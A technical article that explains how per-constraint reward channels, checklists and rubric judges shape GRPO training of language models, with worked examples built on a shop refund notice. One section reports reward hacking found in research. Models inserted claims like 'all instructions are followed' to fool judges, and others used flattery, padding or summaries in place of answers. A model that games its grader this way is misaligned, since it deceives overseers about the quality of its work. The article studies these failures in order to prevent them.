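# Separate reward channels for each constraint, or one scalar reward, in reinforcement learning for language models

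## What is a separate reward for each constraint?

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes several responses to a prompt, a procedure scores each one, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write responses like the high-scoring ones. Many prompts contain several requirements. For example, a shop owner may ask for a refund notice that has fewer than 100 words, states a deadline and uses no exclamation marks. Each checkable requirement like these is a *constraint*, and a notice can meet one while missing another.

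Developers who train on several such scores usually add them up and train on the total, which *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes as the default. The total is a *scalar reward*, a single number for the whole response. The alternative is to keep the score for each constraint, or for a small group of constraints, separate during at least part of training. Each separate score is a *reward channel*. Whether channels are worth using depends on what information is lost when the scores are added, which in turn depends on how the training algorithm uses the total.

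### Sampling, scoring, updating

A language model writes one *token* at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and draws one. Because the draw is random, the same prompt yields different responses on different tries, and reinforcement learning works on those differences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, reduces the update to a product of two things:

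$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \Psi \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$. The gradient term is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The number $\Psi$ measures how good $y$ was. The update makes $y$ more likely if $\Psi$ is positive and less likely if it is negative, but the product doesn't describe what a better response would look like. Training only shifts probability among responses the model already writes, so if none of the sampled notices states the refund deadline, that batch has no example of stating it that the update could reinforce.

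Each score comes from either a reward model or a program. A *reward model* is a second model that developers fit to human judgements. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers train the reward model so that the probability of preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ equals $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. A reward model can score any text, but it only approximates what people want, and Lambert warns that optimising hard against an approximation tends to go wrong. A program can compare a final answer with the known one, run tests on code, or count words. Researchers call training on a program's scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*.

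Code-checked rewards have an obvious attraction. A survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, recounts that the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 used only rules in the stage that taught reasoning, because they feared that the model would learn to exploit flaws in a learned scorer. They brought in reward models for helpfulness and safety later. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) gives a related reason: a reward model is accurate only for text like the text it learned from, and training moves the model away from that text, whereas a rule stays as accurate as it was. (A rule can still be a poor measure of what someone wanted. A three-word notice is under 100 words.)

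Instructions tend to need both sources. *Replay Failures as Successes* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) divides constraints into *hard* ones, which code can check, and *soft* ones, such as style or coherence, which need a judgement about meaning. Another language model, the judge, decides whether the response meets each soft constraint. Either way, the result is 0 or 1. The word limit and the ban on exclamation marks are hard constraints. The refund deadline could be either. If the wording is fixed, code can search for "30 days", but if any clear phrasing counts, a judge has to read the notice.

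With a 0 or a 1 for each constraint, there are two natural ways to say how well a model follows instructions. For a response $y$ to a prompt with $n$ constraints, write $c_k(y)$ for the result on constraint $k$:

$$\text{constraint-level} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} c_k(y), \qquad \text{prompt-level} = \prod_{k=1}^{n} c_k(y)$$

*Constraint-level accuracy* is the share of individual constraints that the responses meet. *Prompt-level accuracy*, which Zhang and colleagues call instruction-level accuracy, is the share of prompts whose response meets every constraint. The two can differ widely. If a model meets each of five constraints 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all five only 59% of the time.

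Either measure can also serve as the reward, but Zhang and colleagues criticize both. The prompt-level reward is sparse because a weak model may never produce a response that meets every constraint, leaving no success to reinforce. The constraint-level reward gives partial credit, but it is ambiguous because two responses can earn the same average by failing different constraints.

### GRPO

Whether a score of 2 is good depends on what the model usually gets on that prompt, so the update uses the *advantage*, which is how much better or worse a response scored than a baseline. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), gets its baseline from a learned value model, which takes a lot of memory because it is about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which doesn't need a value model. GRPO samples several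 responses to the same prompt, called a *rollout group*, and uses their average reward as the baseline. The DeepSeekMath run sampled 64 responses per question, but groups of 8 or 16 are now standard.

For a group of $G$ responses with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread. GRPO then puts the advantages into this objective and adjusts the parameters to increase it:

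$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t} L_{i,t}\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}, \qquad L_{i,t} = \min\!\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $T_i$ is the number of tokens in response $i$, and $L_{i,t}$ is what token $t$ of that response contributes. The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ compares the probability of token $t$ under the updated model with its probability under the model that wrote the response. The ratio starts at 1, and once it has moved more than $\varepsilon$ in the desired direction, clipping removes any incentive to move it further. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model has drifted from a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting. Many recent runs on reasoning tasks omit that penalty.

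The ratio is indexed by both $i$ and $t$, but the advantage is indexed only by $i$, so every token of a response gets the same advantage. This matters for constraints because, if a notice states the deadline correctly and ends with an exclamation mark, the date and the exclamation mark get the same credit or blame.

Not everyone keeps the division by the standard deviation. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes a variant, Dr. GRPO, whose advantage is simply

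$$A_i = r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)$$

The objection is that a small standard deviation inflates the advantages, so prompts on which nearly every response succeeds, or nearly every one fails, get extra weight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, work out how much. When rewards are only right or wrong and $k$ of $G$ responses are right, the standard deviation is

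$$s = \frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

They prove that the strength of the update is proportional to $s$ with the division and to $s^2$ without it. In a group of eight, a four-four split gives 0.5 with the division and 0.25 without, while one success and seven failures give 0.33 and 0.11. The lopsided group therefore has about two thirds of the even group's weight in GRPO, but less than half in Dr. GRPO. The greater relative weight that GRPO gives lopsided groups may be a bias or a benefit. Lambert points out that a single success among many failures may be the example a model most needs to learn from. Practice also varies, and the developers of OLMo 3, an openly documented model, dropped the division.

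Dr. GRPO also removes the factor $1/T_i$ from the objective. With this factor, a long failed response gets a smaller penalty per token than a short failed one, which is undesirable when one of the constraints is a word limit.

In both versions, if all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes no update. This is common. On Big-Math, a collection of some 215,000 maths problems with recorded success rates, Bay and Yearick put the share of such groups at 44% when the group size is eight.

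### The shop notice, scored

Suppose the model writes four notices, and a checker marks each against the three constraints.

| Response | A: under 100 words | B: states the refund deadline | C: no exclamation mark | Sum | Advantage | Advantage without division |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| y2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | +1 | +0.5 |
| y3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |
| y4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 |

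The sums have a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so the advantages are +1 and −1. This is the population standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared deviations by the number of responses. Some implementations divide by one less than the number of responses, which gives advantages of about ±0.87. Averaging the three scores instead of adding them would not change the column with division, because the standard deviation shrinks by the same factor as the rewards.

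Notice y1 includes the deadline but breaks constraint C by using an exclamation mark, while y2 meets C but omits the deadline. GRPO gives them the same advantage and reinforces every token of both, including the exclamation mark in y1. It also lowers the probability of every token in y4, the overlong notice, although y4's punctuation is correct. The two responses that meet C, y2 and y4, have advantages of +1 and −1, which sum to zero. By this crude count, the group gives no net push against exclamation marks, even though half the notices contain one.

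A model can still learn constraint C from the sum. A fifth notice that met all three constraints would score 3 and outrank the other four, and such comparisons accumulate over thousands of groups. But the scalar reward loses information within a group. A prompt-level reward, which requires a notice to meet every constraint, does worse on these four. None of them meets all three constraints, so each would receive 0 and the group would give the model nothing to learn from. Constraint-level accuracy here is 50%, and prompt-level accuracy is zero.

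The idea of keeping goals separate predates language models. Multi-objective reinforcement learning treats the reward as a list with one entry per goal, and studies the trade-offs that arise when no single behaviour is best on every entry. Early work on language models mostly combined goals in a single reward. In 2022 researchers at Anthropic collected separate data on helpfulness and harmlessness. Wang and colleagues recount that a reward model trained on one of the two did worse than chance on the other, but a single model trained on both learned both. From 2023 other developers began to train several reward models for different goals. Meta's Llama 2, for example, had one for helpfulness and another for safety. A separate reward channel for each constraint applies the same idea to the individual requirements of one prompt.

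### Where the feedback can split

Feedback passes through three stages between the checker and the model's parameters, and developers can keep the feedback for each constraint separate at any of them.

*Scoring* is the stage that determines how well a response did. One judge can read the whole instruction and return a single grade, or separate checks can return a result for each constraint. The table above already has separate scores for A, B and C, yet y1 and y2 still end up tied.

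*Combining* turns several scores into one advantage. The simplest way is to add them. A developer can instead rescale each channel within the group before adding (*per-channel normalisation*), count one channel only when the response passes another, or raise the weight of a constraint that the model keeps missing. All of these can separate y1 from y2, but they still produce one number per response, and GRPO applies that number to every token.

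*Credit assignment* is the stage at which the algorithm determines which tokens the feedback should reinforce or suppress. If the feedback for each constraint is still separate at this stage, the algorithm can penalize the exclamation mark in y1 for breaking constraint C without penalizing the sentence that gives the deadline.

Evidence about one stage doesn't carry over to the others. If an experiment shows that three narrow checks grade notices more accurately than one broad judge, that supports scoring the constraints separately, but the three scores could still be added together right afterwards. Likewise, a gain from rescaling the channels doesn't show whether directing feedback at particular words would help.

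## How is an instruction split into constraints, and how is each one scored?

The shop owner's request listed its three constraints, but many prompts don't list theirs, and even a listed constraint can't be used for training until something can check it. Developers who want separate scores therefore first write or extract the constraints. Then they write a program to check each hard constraint and assign a judge or a trained classifier to each soft one.

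### From an instruction to a list

Constraints that researchers add to an instruction themselves don't need to be extracted from it. In *Beyond the Trade-off*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) added constraints to 3,000 ordinary instructions, choosing from 23 hard types (such as valid JSON) and 25 soft types (such as imitating a particular author). They kept five versions of each instruction, with one to five constraints. The versions with fewer constraints give a weak model some successes to learn from. Training without them lowered the model's prompt-level accuracy on IFEval, a benchmark of code-checkable constraints, from 71.7% to 67.7%.

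The constraints in real requests have to be extracted. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) turned 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations into checklists of yes/no questions. In their preferred method, several small models attempt the task, then a larger one reads the attempts, writes down the ways a response can fail, and gives each checklist item an importance weight from 0 to 100. Asking a language model for the list directly is simpler, but tends to produce questions that just repeat the instruction.

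The researchers compared the two methods by hand on 50 instructions. The failure-based lists scored 90 for atomicity (whether each question tests a single thing), and the simple lists scored 68. GPT-4o graded a larger set and gave the two methods nearly equal atomicity scores (99.0 against 98.6), though its overall judgments also favored the failure-based lists.

### Building the checks

To check a hard constraint such as the 100-word limit, a program only has to split the notice at the spaces and count the pieces. Viswanathan and colleagues have a language model write such programs, but only where it is highly confident that code can check the constraint exactly. Oddly, they average the program's result, 0 or 100, with the judge's score instead of letting it overrule the judge, so a 120-word notice that the judge rates 80 for length still scores 40.

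When a program can check a constraint, Ren and colleagues use only the program's result as the score. When they dropped the programs and scored every constraint with a learned scorer, IFEval accuracy fell from 71.7% to 67.5%, and the score on Collie, a benchmark of constrained writing, fell from 27.0 to 20.1.

For soft constraints they train a classifier, and their series of prompts supplies the labels for free. Let $o_k$ be a response to the version with the first $k$ constraints. It probably meets constraint $c_k$, while $o_{k-1}$, a response to the version without $c_k$, probably doesn't. The classifier $f(o, c)$ estimates the probability that response $o$ meets constraint $c$, and training minimises

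$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n}\Big[\log f(o_k, c_k) + \log\big(1 - f(o_{k-1}, c_k)\big)\Big]$$

Some labels will be wrong, since a model may write a friendly notice without being asked to. Still, the labels agreed closely with human rankings, with a Kendall's tau (a measure of agreement between two orderings) of 94, where 100 means the same order.

The reward for a response $y$ is then the average over its constraints:

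$$R(y) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k, \qquad r_k = \begin{cases} f(y, c_k) & \text{if } c_k \text{ is soft} \\ 0 \text{ or } 1, \text{ from code} & \text{if } c_k \text{ is hard} \end{cases}$$

A probability can give a near miss on tone a higher reward than a complete miss, whereas a yes/no verdict would give both zero. Rounding the probabilities to 0 or 1 lowered the score on ComplexBench, another test of instructions with several constraints, from 60.7 to 58.7.

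The classifier's main advantage is speed. The researchers ranked 50 groups of responses by hand and compared each scorer's rankings with their own. QwQ-32B, a much larger model used as a judge, reached a tau of 73.2 but took 35.7 seconds per group. The classifier reached 61.2 in 0.3 seconds, and a reward model trained on preferences reached 48.8. Reinforcement learning has to score every response in every rollout group, so a scorer that is roughly a hundred times faster may be worth some loss of accuracy.

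Training on this reward raised one 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from 72% to 77% in constraint-level accuracy on the benchmark CFBench, and from 36% to 42% in prompt-level accuracy. In *Instructions are all you need* (2025), the same team applied the method to models of up to 32 billion parameters, and their IFEval scores rose by 2.6 to 21.6 points. Those gains are relative to the same models before training, so they don't isolate the effect of scoring constraints separately.

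### A checklist against a single grade

Viswanathan and colleagues sample two responses per prompt, and a judge scores each response 25 times on every checklist item, from 0 to 100. They average the 25 scores for each item, then take a weighted average across items. The separate item scores affect which pairs are used for training, because they keep only the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one item. Within each pair, the response with the higher weighted average becomes the "chosen" one. They then train with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one and, unlike GRPO, needs no fresh samples during training.

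For comparison, they trained the same model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on other kinds of feedback. IFEval scores are prompt-level accuracy under lenient checking, and InFoBench scores are the share of individual requirements met.

| Feedback used in training | IFEval | InFoBench |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 75.0 | 78.1 |
| One overall grade from the same judge | 73.0 | 76.1 |
| Four general qualities, graded separately | 71.5 | 80.0 |
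| Reward model (Skywork) | 75.8 | 82.0 |
| Reward model (ArmoRM) | 73.8 | 83.5 |
| Checklist | 77.3 | 84.1 |

With the same judge, the checklist beat the overall grade by 8 points on InFoBench and 4.3 on IFEval. This is decent evidence for splitting at the scoring stage, but the checklist run also used verifier programs and took 25 judge scores per item instead of 25 in total. Under strict checking, the checklist's gain on IFEval over the untrained model shrinks to 0.1 points. Separate scores for four general qualities (instruction following, helpfulness, truthfulness and honesty) made IFEval results worse, so it seems to matter that the criteria come from the instruction.

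### One criterion at a time, or the whole rubric at once?

A judge can score each criterion on a list separately, or read the whole list and give one grade. Researchers disagree about which works better. Most of the experiments use *rubrics*, which are lists of weighted criteria written for a particular prompt. A criterion may be a constraint from the instruction or something a good answer should contain.

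Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tried both on medical and science questions, with 7 to 20 criteria per question. In *explicit aggregation*, the judge marks each criterion $c_j$ separately as 0 or 1, and the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

with hand-set weights: 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. In *implicit aggregation*, the judge reads the response beside the whole rubric and gives a single rating from 1 to 10.

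Implicit aggregation scored higher on both benchmarks in Papernotes' summary of *Rubrics as Rewards*. The scores were 31.2 against 29.7 on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and 37.6 against 36.9 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. These figures need some caution because the summary's HealthBench scores imply a 22% gain over the baseline, a 1-to-10 grade without a rubric, while the paper reports a gain of up to 31%.

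The two methods differ in how many criteria the judge considers at once, and also in weighting and grading. One uses fixed weights and yes/no marks, while the other lets the judge decide the weighting and choose from ten grades. Gunjal and colleagues suspect the fixed weights, which they call brittle, but when they removed the importance labels in a separate test, the score rose slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%.

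Errors by the judge, GPT-4o-mini, may be a better explanation. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) later compared that model's verdicts with those of a panel of stronger models. GPT-4o-mini gave credit that the panel's majority refused in 10.3% of its verdicts on medical criteria and 19.8% on science criteria. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 4.8% and 5.5%. Explicit aggregation might do better with a judge like GPT-OSS-120B, but nobody has repeated the comparison with one.

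The case for judging criteria singly comes from Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. They argue that a verdict on the whole rubric dilutes the information about each criterion in it. Suppose two responses differ in quality on criterion $m$ by $\Delta_m$. A judge that considers only $m$ prefers the first with probability

$$p_{\text{crit}} = \sigma(\beta \Delta_m)$$

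where $\sigma$ is again the logistic function and $\beta$ measures how sharply the judge discriminates. A judge that considers the whole rubric responds to a mixture:

$$p_{\text{hol}} = \sigma\big(\beta(\alpha_m \Delta_m + Z_m)\big)$$

Here $\alpha_m$ is the weight of criterion $m$ in the overall verdict, and $Z_m$ is the weighted sum of the differences on all the other criteria. Fisher information measures how precisely an observation pins down an unknown quantity. Let $v = p(1-p)$, which is largest when the judge could go either way. Of the information about $\Delta_m$ that a single-criterion verdict gives, an overall verdict gives only the fraction

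$$\alpha_m^2\,\frac{v_{\text{hol}}}{v_{\text{crit}}}$$

When both comparisons are close calls, the two values of $v$ are about equal and cancel, so the fraction is about $\alpha_m^2$. With $K$ equally weighted criteria, this is $1/K^2$. For a rubric of 13 criteria, an overall verdict therefore gives about 1/169 as much information about any one criterion as a verdict on that criterion alone.

This result assumes that the judge is equally good at both tasks and that an overall verdict behaves like a weighted sum. Diluting the information about one criterion matters if a later stage treats the criteria differently from one another. If the training algorithm only needs the average over all $K$ criteria, the advantage disappears, because for close calls $K$ single-criterion verdicts estimate that average about as well as $K$ independent overall verdicts do.

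Motwani and colleagues use a frozen copy of the starting model to compare every pair of responses in a rollout group on one criterion. A response's reward on that criterion is the share of comparisons it wins. In their main experiment, on short fiction, training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps until 13 are active. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the older ones share the rest.

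On FictionBench, where GPT-5.2 compares stories, the trained 4-billion-parameter model beat its starting version 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on absolute grades from a fixed rubric. Three professional annotators preferred the new model's stories to the starting version's in 70.5% of comparisons.

In the ablations, pairwise comparison without the gradual schedule reached 69.6% on FictionBench, while the schedule without pairwise comparison reached only 55.7%, so most of the gain on fiction came from comparing responses. On HealthBench, the schedule contributed more than pairwise comparison. The full method improved the score by 14.6%, the schedule with absolute grades by 13.4%, and the fixed rubric by 8.3%. The researchers attribute this to health criteria being easier to verify, so that absolute grades already work well. No run used separate judgments for all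 13 criteria from the first step onward, so the ablations can't separate the effect of single-criterion judging from that of the schedule.

The judge can also read the whole rubric in one call and return a separate verdict on each criterion, which takes fewer calls than judging each criterion separately. Mahmoud and colleagues do this, as does *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026). Neither paper compares this method with separate calls.

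### How a channel's score goes wrong

Judges are noisy, and Bhattarai and colleagues give an argument for why many small scores should be steadier than one big one. If the errors on different criteria are independent and each has variance $\tau^2$, the weighted average has variance

$$\frac{\tau^2}{M_{\text{eff}}}, \qquad M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_j w_j\right)^2}{\sum_j w_j^2}$$

Three equally weighted criteria give $M_{\text{eff}} = 3$. With weights of 5, 1 and 1 it is only 1.8, because one criterion dominates.

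When one judge scores every criterion for a response, its errors are unlikely to be independent, since a confident tone might raise all the scores together. If each pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, the average of ten equally weighted criteria has 55% of the error variance of a single score, compared with 10% if the errors were independent. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that averaging doesn't remove a bias that always points the same way. Their training also combines the criterion scores into one number, so the update doesn't use information about which element was missing. Their trained model improved on its starting point, but they didn't compare it with one trained on a holistic grade.

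Criteria can also overlap. Gunjal and colleagues give a sample rubric for a question on whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or benzene. One criterion is for contrasting the polarity of the two solvents, and another is for analysing the chemical properties of the acid and the solvents. An answer that explains polarity largely meets both. Under the explicit weights, these two criteria carry 1.7 of the 5.3 available points, so the sum counts much of the same content twice.

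The most troubling error is giving credit for something that isn't in the response, which *MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) calls *vacuous credit*. In one of the paper's examples, someone who has had a stent fitted asks how often they should have follow-up visits and whether that depends on the country. One criterion requires the model to ask where the person lives. The model only says that guidelines vary by location, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

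To measure how often judges give credit for generic statements alone, they took 1,000 responses that a judge had credited during training and had GPT-5.5 edit each one in two ways. One edit deleted everything that could satisfy the criterion and kept the generic statements. The other, a control, deleted the generic statements and kept the required content. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the responses without the required content, compared with 93.1% of the controls. The newer GPT-5.4-mini gave credit to 69.8% and 95.0%. The material is medical, and GPT-5.5 may not have removed every trace of the evidence, but even with a generous allowance for imperfect edits, both judges often gave credit when the required content was missing.

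GRPO compares responses with one another, so a wrong credit on one notice changes the advantages of all of them. In the earlier example only y1 states the refund deadline. Suppose y3 says that "refund deadlines apply", without giving one, and the judge accepts this. Or suppose all three of the other notices contain such a phrase and the judge accepts it every time. The advantages become:

| Response | Correct scores | Deadline wrongly credited to y3 | Deadline wrongly credited to y2, y3 and y4 |
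|---|---|---|---|
| y1 (states the deadline) | +1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| y2 | +1 | +0.58 | +1.73 |
| y3 | −1 | +0.58 | −0.58 |
| y4 | −1 | −1.73 | −0.58 |

Training would otherwise suppress y3, but a single mistake by the judge is enough to make it reinforce y3 as strongly as y1. If the judge makes the same mistake on all three responses, training suppresses the only notice that includes the deadline.

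To address this, Fan and Yoon have the judge give three scores per criterion: whether the response satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the available evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. Removing these checks, along with a related cap on unsupported claims, lowered scores by 1.22 points on the hard subset of HealthBench and 2.59 on a dental imaging benchmark.

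Their full system also rewrites and reweights the rubric during training. On PubMedQA, a set of biomedical research questions, it beat GRPO with a fixed judge by 6 to 20 points, depending on the model. But much of that gap may be due to a weak baseline. With the 4-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 72.4%, Dr. GRPO 76.6%, and the full system 78.4%. Each figure comes from a single training run.

### Harder to game, or more to exploit?

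Even occasional scoring errors matter, because training steers the model toward responses that exploit them. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had newly begun to credit and measured what share of those credits a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share on medical questions rose from 39% to 65%, far above the judge's ordinary error rate. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A better judge therefore helps a great deal, but about one in six of its new credits was still spurious.

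A narrow criterion can mislead even when the judge applies it correctly. Motwani and colleagues trained each model on a single fiction criterion, such as plot coherence. Scores on that criterion kept rising for 200 steps, but the stories' overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined.

Other exploits are cruder. In *AdvancedIF* (2025), which rewards a response only if it meets every criterion, the model began to insert statements like "all instructions are followed" to fool the judge. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists self-praise, flattery and padding among typical exploits. Viswanathan and colleagues saw models write an overview of a response instead of the response itself.

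A list of criteria is easy to repair by adding to it. *AdvancedIF* solved the problem by adding two criteria against such statements, and Viswanathan and colleagues added to every checklist a requirement that the response address the request directly. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a design aimed more at prevention, which uses deterministic checks where possible and shows the judge only the context each criterion needs.

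*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes dropping a random part of the rubric at every training step, so that responses written to a fixed template can't reliably earn a high score. When Motwani and colleagues tried random dropping as a baseline, the win rate rose from 57.5% to 65.7% on FictionBench but fell from 61.1% to 55.4% on a second writing benchmark.

Splitting criteria more finely should help with some errors. Mahmoud and colleagues classified cases where the judge wrongly gave credit, and in 36% of them the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. Splitting such a criterion would give each part its own verdict.

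But splitting an instruction into constraints doesn't add criteria that the rubric leaves out. In the rubrics studied, 90.2% of the weight rewarded responses for including something, and only 8.6% rewarded them for avoiding faults. After training with the stronger judge, the reference panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of medical prompts when it graded by the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it graded without the rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 and conciseness fell by 2.91. In the shop example, the notice would cover every listed item but be too long for the customer.

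On this evidence, splitting an instruction into constraints doesn't alone make the reward hard to game. The model has more places to find a scoring error it can exploit, but the errors are narrower and developers can identify and fix them. Which effect is larger probably depends on how good the judge is and whether the list of constraints penalises faults as well as rewarding content.

Separate scores also help people supervise training. Suppose the share of notices that state the deadline falls from 90% to 60%, while the share without exclamation marks rises from 50% to 80%. The average reward doesn't change, but a chart with one line per constraint shows the drop. Mahmoud and colleagues could sort 53,447 wrong credits by type because the judges had returned a verdict and an explanation for every criterion. However, the chart shows only the judge's verdicts, so vacuous credit would look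 like success. A supervisor can check a channel by repeating the deletion test on a sample, for example by removing the deadline from some credited notices and seeing whether the score drops.

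## When does splitting the reward change what the model learns?

Separate reward channels change what the model learns only if some training step treats them differently. If a developer computes a separate advantage for each constraint and then adds them up, in the simplest case the total equals the advantage of the summed reward, so the model learns the same thing. A chart with one line per constraint still helps a supervisor, but the model learns only from the advantages.

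### Adding centred channels gives back the scalar

Give constraint $k$ a fixed weight $w_k$, so that the scalar reward for response $i$ is $R_i = \sum_k w_k c_k(y_i)$. Write $\bar c_k$ for the group's mean score on constraint $k$. With Dr. GRPO's advantage, which only subtracts the group mean,

$$A_i = R_i - \bar R = \sum_k w_k c_k(y_i) - \sum_k w_k \bar c_k = \sum_k A_{ik}, \qquad A_{ik} = w_k\big(c_k(y_i) - \bar c_k\big)$$

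This works because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means. $A_{ik}$ is the advantage that response $i$ would get from channel $k$ alone. *CoCA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) splits the advantage for rubric rewards in the same way.

In the shop example, three of the four notices are under 100 words, one states the refund deadline and two avoid exclamation marks. Subtracting those means (0.75, 0.25 and 0.5) gives:

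| Response | A: length | B: deadline | C: no exclamation mark | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | +0.25 | +0.75 | −0.50 | +0.50 |
| y2 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| y3 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| y4 | −0.75 | −0.25 | +0.50 | −0.50 |

For y1, 0.25 + 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.50, which is what the scalar reward gave it. The other three totals match too.

The identity still holds under several common variations. Bhattarai and colleagues compare each response with the mean of the other responses in the group, which still subtracts an average. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) describes a run that centres the rewards and then multiplies every advantage by 6. GRPO's division by the standard deviation also preserves the identity if the developer divides every channel by the standard deviation of the total reward, because all the parts are then scaled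 by the same factor.

Clipping creates one small exception. A developer could write a separate clipped objective for each channel and add the objectives instead of the advantages. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.2 and a token in y1 has already become 30% more likely. Under the total advantage of +0.5, clipping stops any further push. With separate objectives, clipping also stops the push from channels A and B, but channel C's −0.5 still pushes the token's probability back down. The two versions give the same gradient until a token's probability has changed by more than 20%.

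### Opposing credits cancel

Each token receives only the total credit across constraints, so positive credit on one constraint can cancel negative credit on another. Zhu and colleagues prove that if a response's credits sum to zero, every token in it gets zero credit, even when the individual credits are large.

Suppose all four notices are short. Two state the deadline and use an exclamation mark, while the other two do neither. Every notice meets two constraints, so every total advantage is zero, although the credits on B and C are all +0.5 or −0.5. The zeros are correct under the summed reward, which counts the four notices as equally good. But the model doesn't learn to state the deadline or to avoid exclamation marks, even though the group contains examples of both.

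Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *BalCapRL* for GRPO with its usual division. They train models to caption images, with separate scores for correctness, completeness and language quality. If the developer adds the scores first, a caption's advantage within a given set of competing captions depends only on its total score. An accurate but sparse caption and a complete but careless one can therefore get the same advantage.

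Unequal weights would break many of these ties. Three yes/no constraints allow eight patterns of results, but equal weights give only four different totals. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, all eight totals differ, and y1 (6 points) outranks y2 (5 points). But weights only change how the responses rank, and can't penalize the exclamation mark in y1 specifically.

These conflicts are common. In Zhu and colleagues' training runs, the total advantage had the opposite sign to at least one criterion's credit in 54.6% of responses to medical questions and 50.4% of responses to science questions. But a rubric can have a dozen or more criteria, and one minor criterion with the opposite sign is enough to count as a conflict, so a conflict doesn't mean the feedback is wasted. All four notices in the table above are in conflict by this measure, but the model can still learn from the group.

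### What makes separate channels matter

Five changes to the procedure break the identity:

- *Rescaling each channel by its own spread.* This gives the channels new relative weights in every group. GRPO's advantage doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards in a group, as *ViRA* (2026) proves in work on agents that read very high-resolution images. Scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 therefore produce the same advantages as scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, so a channel with tiny differences can count as much as one with large differences. Liu and colleagues' GDPO rescales channels in this way on purpose.
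- *Combining the channels non-linearly*, for example by multiplying them or by counting one only when another passes. The mean of a product isn't generally the product of the means, so the split no longer works.
- *Changing the weights during training.* At each step the identity still holds for the current weights, but no single fixed sum describes the whole run.
- *Training on one channel at a time*, which is the extreme case of changing weights. One channel has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, until they switch.
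- *Giving different tokens different credit.* Credits that sum to zero can then still have an effect, because they fall on different words. Zhu and colleagues' method does this.

These changes aren't interchangeable. Token-level credit would help in the group where the deadline and the exclamation mark cancelled, but rescaling wouldn't, because channels B and C have the same spread and would still cancel.

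The list can also be used to check claims about separate rewards. If a method does none of the five things listed, any gain must come from something other than splitting the reward, most likely from better scores. Bhattarai and colleagues' method does none of the five, and they attribute the benefit of their rubric to measurement.

### Meeting each constraint often, or all of them at once

The identity shows what a sum does with the channels, but not whether the sum is a good thing to maximise. For example, a prompt might have two constraints, A and B, and a model might have three possible *policies*, or ways of responding. P always meets A and never B, Q does the reverse, and R meets both in 40% of responses and neither in the rest. A model could also mix P and Q, using each half the time.

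| Policy | Meets A | Meets B | Average of the two rates | Product of the two rates | Meets both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
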